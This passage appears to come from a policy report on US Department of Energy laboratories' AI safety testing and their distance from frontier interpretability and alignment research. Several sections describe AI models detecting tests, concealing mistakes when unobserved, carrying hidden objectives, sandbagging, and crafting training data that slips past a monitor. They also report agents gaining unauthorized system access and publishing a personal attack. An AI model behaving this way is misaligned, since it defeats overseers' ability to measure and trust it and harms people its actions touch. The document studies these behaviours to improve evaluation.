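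A small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chairs the taskforce. The unit was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The first members of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's taskforce came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) names ten of the department's laboratories as members: Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Sandia and Savannah River. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than 10 agencies.

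Membership alone shows little about what a laboratory contributes, but PNNL (2024) was unusually specific and named its two representatives. Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist, expected to help evaluate models before their release and judge whether people could use them for harm. Nathan Hodas led the laboratory's investment in generative AI.

### What the evaluators can see

In May 2026 the center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements allow the government to test models before release, including in classified environments. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the center had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Evaluators from across the government may take part and regularly give feedback through TRAINS,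 so laboratory staff could help test these models. NIST has not said how many of the evaluations involved laboratory staff.

Developers frequently give evaluators versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Suppose that a public model gives useful answers to 2 of 100 questions about nerve agents. If a version without safeguards answers 60, the model contains dangerous information, and anyone who gets round the safeguards can obtain it. If that version also answers only 2, the model probably contains little such information, and the safeguards matter much less. Evaluators with only the public version could not tell these cases apart.

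NIST's description does not mention access to a model's weights, training data or internal activity, so evaluators may see only its answers.

The center probably needs outside experts because it is very small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Sandia alone spent 26 times as much on LDRD in fiscal 2025. The center has also lost two directors since April 2026 and has no permanent leader. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

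### The biosafety pilot

In a pilot with the AI Safety Institute, a joint team from Sandia and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratories red-teamed a large language model for biosafety. In such a test, specialists typically ask the model for help with dangerous work and judge whether its answers are correct and detailed enough to be useful. President Biden requested the work in a national security memorandum in October 2024. Sandia's two-sentence account of the pilot appears to be the only public one. It uses the institute's original name, so the pilot probably took place before the institute was renamed in June 2025.

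Sandia describes the pilot as successful, which may mean only that the team completed it. The laboratories have not published the model's name, the number of testers, the kinds of questions the testers asked or what they found. It is also unclear whether the team tested a version without safeguards. The pilot is therefore evidence that the two laboratories can organize such a test, but not that the model was safe or that their method was good.

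### A classifier for nuclear questions

NNSA worked with Anthropic to test whether its Claude models would reveal dangerous nuclear information. It began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later planned to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed the testing was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

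After a year of red-teaming, the two sides began to build a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA could not hand over everything it knew, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic describes how they worked around this:

1. NNSA wrote a list of signs that a conversation might be dangerous, at a classification level that let it share the list with the company.
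2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Anthropic generated artificial test prompts, using examples from NNSA, and ran them through the classifier.
4. NNSA checked whether the results matched the expected labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the test.

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the classifier was tested on more than 300 artificial prompts. It caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly.

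These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, so if h is the harmful share, 0.052h = 0.038 and h is about 0.73. Only about 80 of the little over 300 prompts were therefore harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3 percent of harmless conversations would have a reasonable chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them.

Even a low rate of false alarms matters when real threats are rare. The share of alarms that are real is:

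db / [db + f(1 − b)]

Here b is the share of conversations that are dangerous, d is the share of dangerous conversations that the classifier catches, and f is the share of harmless conversations that it flags. Suppose 1 in 10,000 nuclear conversations is dangerous and f is 1 percent. In a million conversations, the classifier would catch about 95 of the 100 dangerous ones but also flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged conversations would be dangerous.

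Anthropic thought the test suggested that the classifier would not flag legitimate discussions. But after the company began using it on a portion of Claude's traffic, it flagged some conversations that were only about events in the Middle East. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, which is better evidence than the artificial prompts because the red-teamers did not know the classifier was running. Anthropic has not published error rates for real conversations, and the rate of missed threats would be particularly hard to estimate because nobody knows how many threats there were.

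Anthropic planned to share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar classifiers with NNSA. Anthropic thanks the DOE laboratories for their help but does not name them.

### Help with laboratory work at Los Alamos

A classifier for dangerous questions does not show whether the answers would enable anyone to do dangerous work. In biology, practical skill is often a bigger obstacle than knowledge. Los Alamos and OpenAI therefore announced in 2024 that they would study whether a model could help people do hands-on laboratory work. OpenAI said that a new AI Risks Technical Assessment Group at Los Alamos would lead the laboratory's work.

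Los Alamos National Laboratory originally planned to test experts using GPT-4o with vision and voice. In early trials with volunteers, a version of ChatGPT with video and audio was distracting and often gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. The final study tested novices and used o1, a reasoning model, through typed prompts.

For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues recruited ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They randomly assigned five to use the internet alone and five to use the internet and o1. Each volunteer had to insert a gene for proinsulin, a precursor of insulin, into *E. coli* bacteria, grow the bacteria and get them to make the protein. The work took three days, and anyone who failed could try again. The team used a mass spectrometer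 to look for traces of proinsulin.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Proinsulin confirmed | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Ten people are too few to establish the large apparent effect in the first row. There are 210 ways to choose which four of the ten finish first time, and 55 of them put at least three in the o1 group. If o1 made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about 26 percent of the time. In the last row, which comes closest to measuring whether the experiment worked, the groups differed by one person.

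The team also helped volunteers who were stuck, which may have hidden some of the difference between the groups. Some users of o1 said its long answers slowed them down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues call the results "consistent with" the model improving people's skills, but state that the study was too small for statistical significance. Their wording is safer to rely on than that of an earlier Los Alamos National Laboratory announcement, *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), which made the stronger claim that the findings showed ways AI can improve novices' skills.

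The team also argued that such studies should not aim for statistical significance, because people and circumstances vary too much. It preferred detailed records of how people use the model and where they go wrong. These records can suggest safeguards. For example, because the early trials ran into problems with equipment, the team suggested that a model might refuse to give specific instructions for operating it. But a company deciding whether to release a model also needs to know roughly how much it helps, and only a larger study could provide that.

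Time is a serious obstacle, because one such study can take months and companies release new models faster than that. As a compromise, the team proposes running a few large experiments, finding the steps where AI helps most, and turning those steps into tests that software can run on every new model. This would link the tests to what people can do with AI, whereas EAIRA and SciTrust mostly grade a model's answers.

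### What Executive Order 14409 gives to DOE

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2, 2026. The order gives DOE and its laboratories no specific task. It directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop classified benchmarks for models' cyber capabilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

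The agencies must consult several White House officials and NIST, and coordinate with "other agencies, as appropriate". DOE could take part under that phrase, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does not include DOE in its list of tasks and responsible agencies. The benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, so the order does not draw on the laboratories' main advantage, their knowledge of nuclear weapons. In October 2024, by contrast, DOE's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* described the department and NNSA as leading work to understand and reduce AI risks.

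The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed three days after the order, gives DOE further duties and replaces the 2024 memorandum behind the biosafety pilot. It directs the Energy Secretary, along with defence and intelligence officials, to form partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI from theft and other threats. The partnerships may include joint red-teaming and security research. The secretary must also help plan secure computing facilities and a range for testing AI, and apply AI to national security through the Genesis Mission.

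However, the memorandum makes defence and intelligence officials responsible for standardizing national-security tests, and that provision does not mention the Energy Secretary. The memorandum also tells agencies in general to prioritize research on making AI reliable, robust, "steerable" and controllable. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to alignment. DOE could cite this passage to justify such research, but the memorandum provides no money for it.

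Outsiders cannot tell whether DOE has since gained a role in the cyber tests. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the administration had settled the details by August 3. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the administration still had not released those details in September. In November the administration declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

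The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges who meets it. It proposes independent assessors from research centres that work with the Defense Department. Its examples include MIT Lincoln Laboratory but no DOE laboratory. That choice makes sense for cyber tests, but bills in Congress would give DOE a larger part in testing AI.

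### Knowing what is dangerous and knowing how a model behaves

In the two better-documented projects, the laboratories or NNSA supplied expertise on the danger and the company expertise on the model. NNSA knew which nuclear questions were worrying, and Anthropic built the classifier. Los Alamos designed the biology experiment, while OpenAI provided the models and explained how they worked.

The government's knowledge is hard to replace because a company's engineers may be unable to tell whether an answer about a weapon is correct, and most of them could not legally see the information needed to check it. But that knowledge is of limited use for explaining why a model gave an answer or predicting what it will do next. A weapons designer who gets a poor answer to a difficult question can judge the answer, but has no special ability to tell whether the model lacked the information, the question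 was badly worded, or the model held back because it detected that it was being tested.

DualChem, a chemistry test the center developed with the company Scale AI, shows why both kinds of expertise are needed. Scale AI tried the test's 600 questions on roughly 30 frontier models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the models usually answered even when they had recognized that a question could serve a harmful purpose, and that they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. Chemists were needed to rate the risks and benefits. Finding out why the models answered despite recognizing a risk would require studying the models.

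Other failures involve no secret knowledge. Days before the administration settled its cyber tests, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems, and a list of dangerous nuclear facts would not have helped anyone predict those breaches.

Access to unreleased models could still teach laboratory staff how to get a model to show its full abilities, how much its safeguards conceal, and how quickly its knowledge improves between versions. Few academics have this opportunity. However, what staff learn from a version without safeguards may not apply to the public one, since removing the safeguards changes the behaviour they may want to predict. If staff see only a model's answers, they also get little practice in interpretability, for which open models would be more useful.

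### How much can they publish?

The Los Alamos team was able to publish every volunteer's results because making proinsulin in *E. coli* is a harmless stand-in for dangerous work. Scale published overall scores for DualChem but kept the questions private, partly so that developers could not train models on them. Both are reasonable ways to share results without helping an attacker.

The center has become more secretive. It used to publish evaluations, including findings about security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In June 2026, after reports that officials had ordered it to stop, Senator Ted Budd wrote a letter asking for publication to resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Publication had not resumed by November, according to the Associated Press. The center still publishes guidance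 on methods, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring how much AI improves people's abilities.

Laboratory staff can therefore probably publish methods and experiments that use harmless substitutes more easily than results for a named frontier model. They have good reasons to keep dangerous questions and successful answers secret, but withholding the number of tests or a rough error rate is harder to justify, since Anthropic published both for a classifier that deals with nuclear weapons. Sandia and Livermore could presumably release as much about their biosafety pilot.

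## How close this work is to frontier interpretability and alignment research

Frontier interpretability research has recently moved closer to the laboratories' question of whether people can rely on a model for a stated use. For years, researchers in the field mainly aimed to explain completely how a neural network works. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had shifted towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

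*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives several reasons for the change. Developers mostly monitor models by reading their answers and written reasoning, which works less well as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The design of Livermore's looped model raised this worry, but ordinary models are apparently heading in the same direction. Models have also misbehaved in ways that need investigating, and the investigation often depends on what was happening inside the model when it acted.

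Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to specific safety problems where the team can measure its progress.

### Turning a model's internal activity into text

While a language model works, it represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers called activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present Anthropic's method for translating these numbers into sentences. The team trains two modified copies of the model. One turns an activation h into a text z, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training reduces the average error:

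L = E[‖h − R(z)‖²]

R(z) is the rebuilt activation. In the finished versions, the rebuilt activations accounted for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the originals.

The method has helped diagnose a real fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The translated activations suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the team to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

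The best-known finding is from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which reports on a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files. Claude never wrote that it suspected a test, but the translated activations contained signs of suspicion 16 percent of the time. The figure was 26 percent on a popular set of coding problems and below 1 percent in real conversations.

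Nobody can check these figures directly, and the translations sometimes include details that are plainly false. A translation can be false even when the reconstruction error is low. The copies start their training on text Claude wrote, and *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested what happens if this text is implausible. On a small open model, the resulting system rebuilt the activations almost as accurately as usual, although 99.3 percent of its statements were implausible. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other means. In one check, the team took a translation that mentioned a planned rhyme, replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", and converted the edited text back into an activation. This changed Claude's rhyme about half the time, so the translation had captured at least part of what the model was using.

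### Test awareness in open models

Researchers outside the companies have found something similar with much simpler tools. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open-weight models at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study. In each pair, one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. Subtracting the activations within each pair and averaging the results gives a direction v:

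v = (1/16) Σ [a(real user) − a(evaluator)]

The researchers scored new prompts by how far their activations pointed along v. At each model's best layer, a real conversation scored higher than a test question more than 70 percent of the time.

A separate model, acting as judge, found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers. When the researchers pushed activations towards the evaluator side of the direction in four of the models, the judge's average score rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, so the direction has some influence on what a model writes.

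However, the prompts that looked most like tests according to v were hardly more likely than others to produce answers that mentioned a test. For four of the six models, the correlation was no better than for a random direction. The models may recognize tests without mentioning them, but v may also partly measure something else, such as the difference in style between casual chat and benchmark questions.

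Two of the models come with checkpoints from several stages of training. In both, the distinction was already present before the model was trained to be an assistant, and it became clearer once that training began. Argonne could run the same experiment on AuroraGPT.

### Training data that passes screening

Developers screen training data for harmful content. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested how much protection this gives by asking Claude for examples that would get past a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses but still leave a small research model misaligned after training. Claude could practise against the monitor and, given enough attempts, it succeeded, mostly by hiding the misaligned behaviour in fiction and role-play.

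The game was deliberately one-sided, and screening is only one of Anthropic's defences. But the result fits with a case in which nobody was trying to hide anything. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) examines a version of Google's Gemini that had learned from replies written by a "teacher" model. Its unwanted traits included blackmail in a highly contrived scenario and confusion about dates. Removing certain prompts and their replies from the training data did not get rid of these two traits, but having a different teacher answer the same prompts did. The traits apparently came from the teacher in a form the filters could not detect.

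### Five points of comparison

The table compares frontier research with the laboratories' published work. In the column on danger, "nature" refers to scarce data, noise, unfamiliar conditions and inherently difficult problems.

| Research | Models studied | Main question | Source of danger | Access needed | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier interpretability and alignment | The most capable language models, and open ones | Why does the model behave this way, and when would it behave differently? | The model itself, and misuse | Activations, weights, often training data | Finding, predicting or removing an unwanted behaviour |
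| Sandia | Models that assist simulations; component classifiers | Is there enough evidence to rely on the model? | Nature | Test data and development records | Evidence that satisfies reviewers for a stated use |
| Livermore | Image classifiers; open language models | Can the model withstand attack? | An outside attacker | Weights and gradients | Correct or harmless answers under attack |
| Pacific Northwest | Nuclear detectors; small networks; language models up to 6.9 billion parameters | What has the model learned, and what evidence does it use? | Nature | Weights and activations | An explanation that experts can test |
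| Oak Ridge | General and scientific language models | Is the model accurate and safe enough for science? | Nature, attackers and misuse | Answers | High scores, or weaknesses found |
| Argonne | Commercial language models; AuroraGPT | Can the model help with research? | Nature | Mostly answers | Work that a scientist can use |
| Los Alamos | Image classifiers; models linking images and text | Has someone altered the input? Do different networks learn the same things? | An outside attacker | Weights and gradients | Attacks removed or detected |

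The two fields differ more in the source of danger than in the size of their models. A seismic classifier cannot benefit from a wrong answer, so its developers are right to worry about unfamiliar rock and hostile governments. An AI agent, however, can cause trouble without an attacker. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models, running without their cyber safeguards for an evaluation, gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. A misconfigured test environment had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

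More than one company's models have shown such behaviour. Anthropic (2026) describes simulations in which researchers looked for harmful behaviour by AI agents built on models from six developers. It also recounts a real case in which an agent published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its proposed change. The researchers were searching for failures, so the simulations can show what is possible but not how often it happens.

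### Which methods carry over

*Adversarial training* is similar to how developers train language models against misuse. They search for prompts that make a model misbehave and then train it to respond properly, much as Livermore's researchers did with altered pictures. Livermore has also done a small demonstration of a patch against jailbreaks in language models.

Evidence from frontier research is encouraging but less direct. Anthropic had AI agents devise extra training to reduce ten failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. The best method also worked on a model 4.5 times as large, and the trained model remained safer in an audit with longer conversations. These results support extra training in general but don't show how much a search for the worst case contributes. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* adds that such audits are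 only proxies for real misbehaviour, and that the team did not test whether the gains would persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

*Comparing representations* carries over best to frontier alignment research. A model trained on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, may start to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) studied why in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, models trained on bad advice or insecure code gave misaligned answers to 60 to 70 percent of unrelated harmful prompts, compared with almost none for models trained on correct examples. The researchers compared the internal features of the aligned and misaligned models and found ten that mattered most. One of these, a "toxic persona", could induce misaligned answers 40 percent of the time.

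Pacific Northwest applied the same logic when it looked inside copies of BERT that seemed alike on a standard test to find out why they differed elsewhere. The frontier study went further by changing a feature and observing the effect on behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo and colleagues, 2026) used another comparison to explain why the bad behaviour spreads. A model can learn to misbehave either only on the narrow task or generally, and the general solution fits the training data better and is harder to disturb. Both studies support comparing representations, but they used different tools from Pacific Northwest's stitching, which has not yet been shown to work on models of this size.

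*Uncertainty estimates* could help developers train models to express confidence honestly. Answers given with 70 percent confidence should be right about 70 percent of the time, and a laboratory can measure whether they are. Concealed uncertainty was one of the ten failures that Anthropic's agents reduced, which suggests that training can help.

A model can be well calibrated on average and still be biased on the questions that matter. According to Qureshi's summary of an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, Claude gave lower estimates of the chance that the AI investment bubble would burst if the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, its developer, but not if the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. Suppose that 10 of a model's 1,000 forecasts concern its developer and that it skews each of these by 20 percentage points. Averaged over all the forecasts, the error is only 0.2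 points, which an ordinary calibration test would probably miss.

*Validation practice* should be useful for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Sandia's scales already require developers to name the use and show that their tests match it. But a published safety case for a frontier model that relies on any of the laboratories' scales is hard to find, so applying the scales this way is still mostly a plausible idea.

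As part of this practice, Sandia's simulation developers check their code on a problem whose exact solution they know. Anthropic researchers independently did something similar in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, using the training data, the model's internal features and attempts to provoke it. This is good evidence that auditing methods can find a planted objective. But a code that passes a textbook problem can still fail on a real one, and an objective that arises by accident might likewise be harder to find.

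### A model that behaves well only when it detects a test

All of these methods could give good results for a model that is pursuing the wrong aim. Suppose an AI agent runs a seismic monitoring network. Its developers want accurate reports, but training has taught it to seem reliable. It classifies events well, its probabilities are calibrated, and it is robust to tampering with its inputs. It admits all its mistakes whenever it detects a test, but conceals a mistake in 20 percent of its reports when it thinks the work is real.

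Suppose that it recognizes 95 percent of tests and never mistakes real work for a test. The rate of concealment that testers see is:

0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01

The testers measure a rate of 1 percent, but the true rate in use is 20 percent. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of the rate in testing more precise. After 10,000 tests, the testers would be confident that this rate was between about 0.8 and 1.2 percent.

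An assessor using **Sandia's maturity scales** would check whether the tests matched the intended use, and would conclude that they did if the comparison covered only the seismic data. An assessor who also considered whether the agent could detect that it was being tested would find no evidence on this and give a low score, which would be a useful warning but would not reveal the problem. Measuring disagreement among copies of the agent would add little, because copies trained in the same way would probably all behave well during tests.

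Livermore's adversarial training would search for situations in which an agent concealed a mistake and train it to stop. This could make the agent honest or better at recognizing tests, and its test scores would improve either way. The Stormbreaker testbed is more promising because users can change an agent's instructions, tools or surroundings one at a time. If concealment appeared only after they replaced an artificial-looking tool with a real one, they would have found the cue the agent uses to recognize tests.

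**Pacific Northwest's attribution methods** would show which inputs led an agent to report a mistake honestly. They might highlight the log entry that recorded the mistake, but the attribution map could look the same whether the agent was sincerely honest or was honest only because it suspected a test. Attribution could detect a simple cue, such as a computer named "sandbox", because hiding the name would make the agent less honest. But a model may recognize a test from the whole situation, perhaps because the files are too tidy and the opportunity to misbehave is too convenient, and then no single part of the input would stand out.

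Stitching has a better chance. If the laboratory had a second agent that it knew to be honest, it could find the layers where the two agents began to differ, as Pacific Northwest did with its BERT models. Such an agent would be hard to get, so the laboratory might have to use an earlier checkpoint of the agent under study instead.

Oak Ridge's SciTrust would give the agent a high ethics score, because its questions are plainly a test. Photon could do better because it runs 60,000 prompts an hour. In that time it would find about 600 cases of concealment, and someone who read them might notice that they came from the most realistic prompts. This assumes that the agent fails to spot the test in prompts scattered throughout the set. If all the prompts came from a template that the agent recognized, Photon would find no concealment.

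**Argonne's field-style experiments** come closest to the conditions in which the agent misbehaves, because they use work that scientists want done. Someone would still have to know about each mistake to notice that the agent had concealed it, which Argonne could arrange by planting known errors in otherwise real tasks.

**Los Alamos's attack detector** was built for a different purpose, but it could be useful here because its statistic measures whether two batches of inputs look different to a model. If it were applied to the agent's activations during tests and during real work, a value near zero would suggest that the agent had little basis for telling the two apart. A high value could prompt developers to make their tests more realistic, although a difference in subject matter would also raise it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that more realistic tests reduced the signs of suspicion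 in Claude's activations. The laboratory's method for cleaning pictures would not help, because nobody has tampered with the agent's inputs.

The frontier methods would not settle the question either. Heidari's direction might show that the agent recognizes a test, but many models recognize tests without behaving differently. Researchers would have to suppress this signal and see whether the agent started concealing mistakes. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports a related experiment on models that deliberately underperformed in tests. Steering along a direction like Heidari's had minimal effect, while changing features found by a sparse autoencoder was moderately successful at recovering the hidden abilities.

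Anthropic's translations of activations could suggest a motive, but not reliably. In another game with a planted motive, an AI auditor without access to the training data found the motive 12 to 15 percent of the time when it used these translations, and less than 3 percent of the time when it used other tools. Frontier researchers' advantage is therefore that they are asking the right question and have some tools designed to answer it, though those tools still fail most of the time on a hard case.

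### Berkeley and Brookhaven

Two other DOE laboratories have groups whose subjects overlap with this work. One is Brookhaven National Laboratory's group for AI theory and security, which supports both the Office of Science and NNSA. According to Brookhaven's *AI Theory and Security*, the group works on mathematical foundations, robustness and the safety of AI systems, and assesses security risks in models already in use. The description names no models or results, so it doesn't show how close the group is to frontier research.

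At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the statistician Michael Mahoney has led a machine learning and analytics group. In 2021, he and two colleagues outside the laboratory showed that statistical patterns in a network's weights can help distinguish well-trained models from poorly trained ones without any test data. The method is unusual because it examines the weights directly, and it works on large public models. But it estimates how well a model was trained and doesn't explain what the model computes, so a model that had learned to recognize tests could still score well.

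### How close each laboratory comes

A laboratory can reasonably be called "close" if it has published work that examines or changes a language model's internals to explain or control its behaviour. It is "partly close" if it has suitable methods or access but has not published such work, and "distant" if it mainly evaluates models from the outside. Even a laboratory rated "close" is well short of the frontier, because no DOE laboratory has published a study of whether a language model pursues a hidden aim.

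| Laboratory | Grade | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific Northwest | Close | Located where language models with different habits diverge internally | Small or old models; little public work on them since 2023 |
| Livermore | Close | Altered selected layers to resist jailbreaks; helped build a model that reasons internally | Mostly concerned with outside attackers |
| Argonne | Partly close | Has AuroraGPT's weights, data and checkpoints | Published tests mostly use answers |
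| Los Alamos | Partly close | Compared what different networks learn | Mostly image classifiers |
| Oak Ridge | Distant | Tests frontier models for harmful help and ethics | Published tests use only answers, despite access to FORGE-L |
| Sandia | Distant | Careful standards for evidence; recognizes the value of sparse autoencoders | Little public work on language models' internals |

Pacific Northwest is probably the closest of the six because its mathematicians study what a network has learned and test their answers by intervening in the network or proving a theorem. Livermore could fairly be ranked first because its work on language models is more recent and its researchers know more about training them. But a jailbreak patch can work without anyone understanding why the model complied, and Livermore's published work on Huginn did more to extend the model's hidden reasoning than to make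 it readable.

Argonne's grade mostly reflects what it could do. One study tracing an unwanted behaviour through AuroraGPT's checkpoints would be enough to raise it. Los Alamos has a relevant idea but tested it on the wrong kind of model. Its finding that robust networks resemble each other would matter much more if it held for language models.

Sandia's low grade measures how far its work is from interpretability, not the quality of that work. If safety cases become the normal way to justify releasing a frontier model, Sandia's experience in deciding what evidence is enough could be more useful than another laboratory's experience studying model activations.

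The UK AI Security Institute is an example of a public body that would earn a higher grade. Its Model Transparency team followed up Anthropic's finding that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks during training also began to misbehave elsewhere. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom investigated the effect outside Anthropic's training systems and released their code and some model checkpoints. A comparable public study from a DOE laboratory is hard to find.

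## Whether these groups could seed interpretability and alignment research

The UK government started its AI Security Institute with £100 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. It could then hire people to suit the task. A DOE laboratory would instead have to start with a few researchers who have relevant skills, then find someone to support them. To seed interpretability and alignment research, such a group would have to grow into a lasting programme on why capable models behave as they do and how to change that behaviour. The programme would need a full-time core staff, an official mandate, funding that outlasts a single project, access to capable models, and freedom to publish.

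### A core of staff

Pacific Northwest and Livermore do the work closest to frontier research, and each has a handful of people who could form the core of an interpretability and alignment group. Argonne could draw on the larger team that evaluates AuroraGPT, the lab's own language model.

A very small group can do useful research. Three researchers at Mila carried out the study of test awareness in six open models. But a group that small is fragile, and Pacific Northwest's public work on the internals of language models became hard to find after 2023. The Federation of American Scientists proposes 80 to 150 technical staff for an enlarged government centre on AI risks, and no DOE laboratory has publicly shown that it has even a tenth of that number working on interpretability or alignment.

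DOE's push to use AI in science is also drawing people with relevant experience towards building models. Court Corley, who once named AI assurance as a priority at Pacific Northwest, now co-leads an effort to build self-improving AI systems. Tommie Catanach of Sandia helped study how far to trust seismic classifiers' uncertainty estimates, and now leads a project to build a model for Bayesian scientific reasoning. Both may bring their earlier interests to the new work, but they will have less time to study other people's models.

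AI companies can offer far higher salaries than Pacific Northwest has advertised for assurance staff. Security clearance requirements rule out most foreign researchers. Los Alamos and Pacific Northwest are far from the San Francisco Bay Area, where many frontier AI researchers live, although Livermore is within commuting distance.

### Does the Genesis Mission provide a mandate?

The national security memorandum of June 2026 encourages research on controllable AI but does not fund it. The Genesis Mission, DOE's AI-for-science programme, is the obvious place to look for a stronger mandate. President Trump launched it by Executive Order 14363 on November 24, 2025.

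The programme aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. Laboratory staff and companies are building its shared platform, which connects supercomputers, AI models, data and scientific instruments. The Department of Energy has also named 26 challenges for researchers to tackle with AI. Examples in its slides include planning the power grid, running particle accelerators and making eight decades of nuclear research searchable.

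In March 2026 the department invited applications for $293.76 million. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2026), a presentation for applicants, divides the call into 21 topics and 99 focus areas. Seventeen topics come from the 26 challenges, and the other four cover platform needs. None of the 21 topics is interpretability or alignment. The nearest is cybersecurity for scientific work that relies on AI, which includes reducing attacks on models, according to a summary by dkNET, an information network for biomedical researchers. The summary also lists trustworthy AI for software under the topic on scientific computer code.

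The call does use some of the vocabulary of trustworthy AI. Grantable's *The Genesis Mission*, which reproduces much of the text, shows that the department wants "explainable AI solutions" for nuclear energy, with verification and validation suited to "high consequence systems". The department also wants interpretable systems for designing materials, and power-grid tools whose recommendations operators can understand and check. Sandia's methods for grading evidence would suit several of these projects. But the call treats explanation as a desirable quality in a scientific tool. A team could meet that requirement by building a reactor model that engineers can follow, without learning anything about why a language model conceals a mistake.

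Another obstacle is that the department requires teams in the first phase to show progress toward an "AI advantage", such as better predictions or faster experiments. A study of how a model recognizes that it is being tested could be excellent research without speeding up any science.

In July 2026 DOE chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, according to UT Austin's *Department of Energy’s New AI-for-Science ‘Genesis Mission’ Awards Funding*. The table groups the titles in DOE's *GM RFA Awards List* (2026) by subject.

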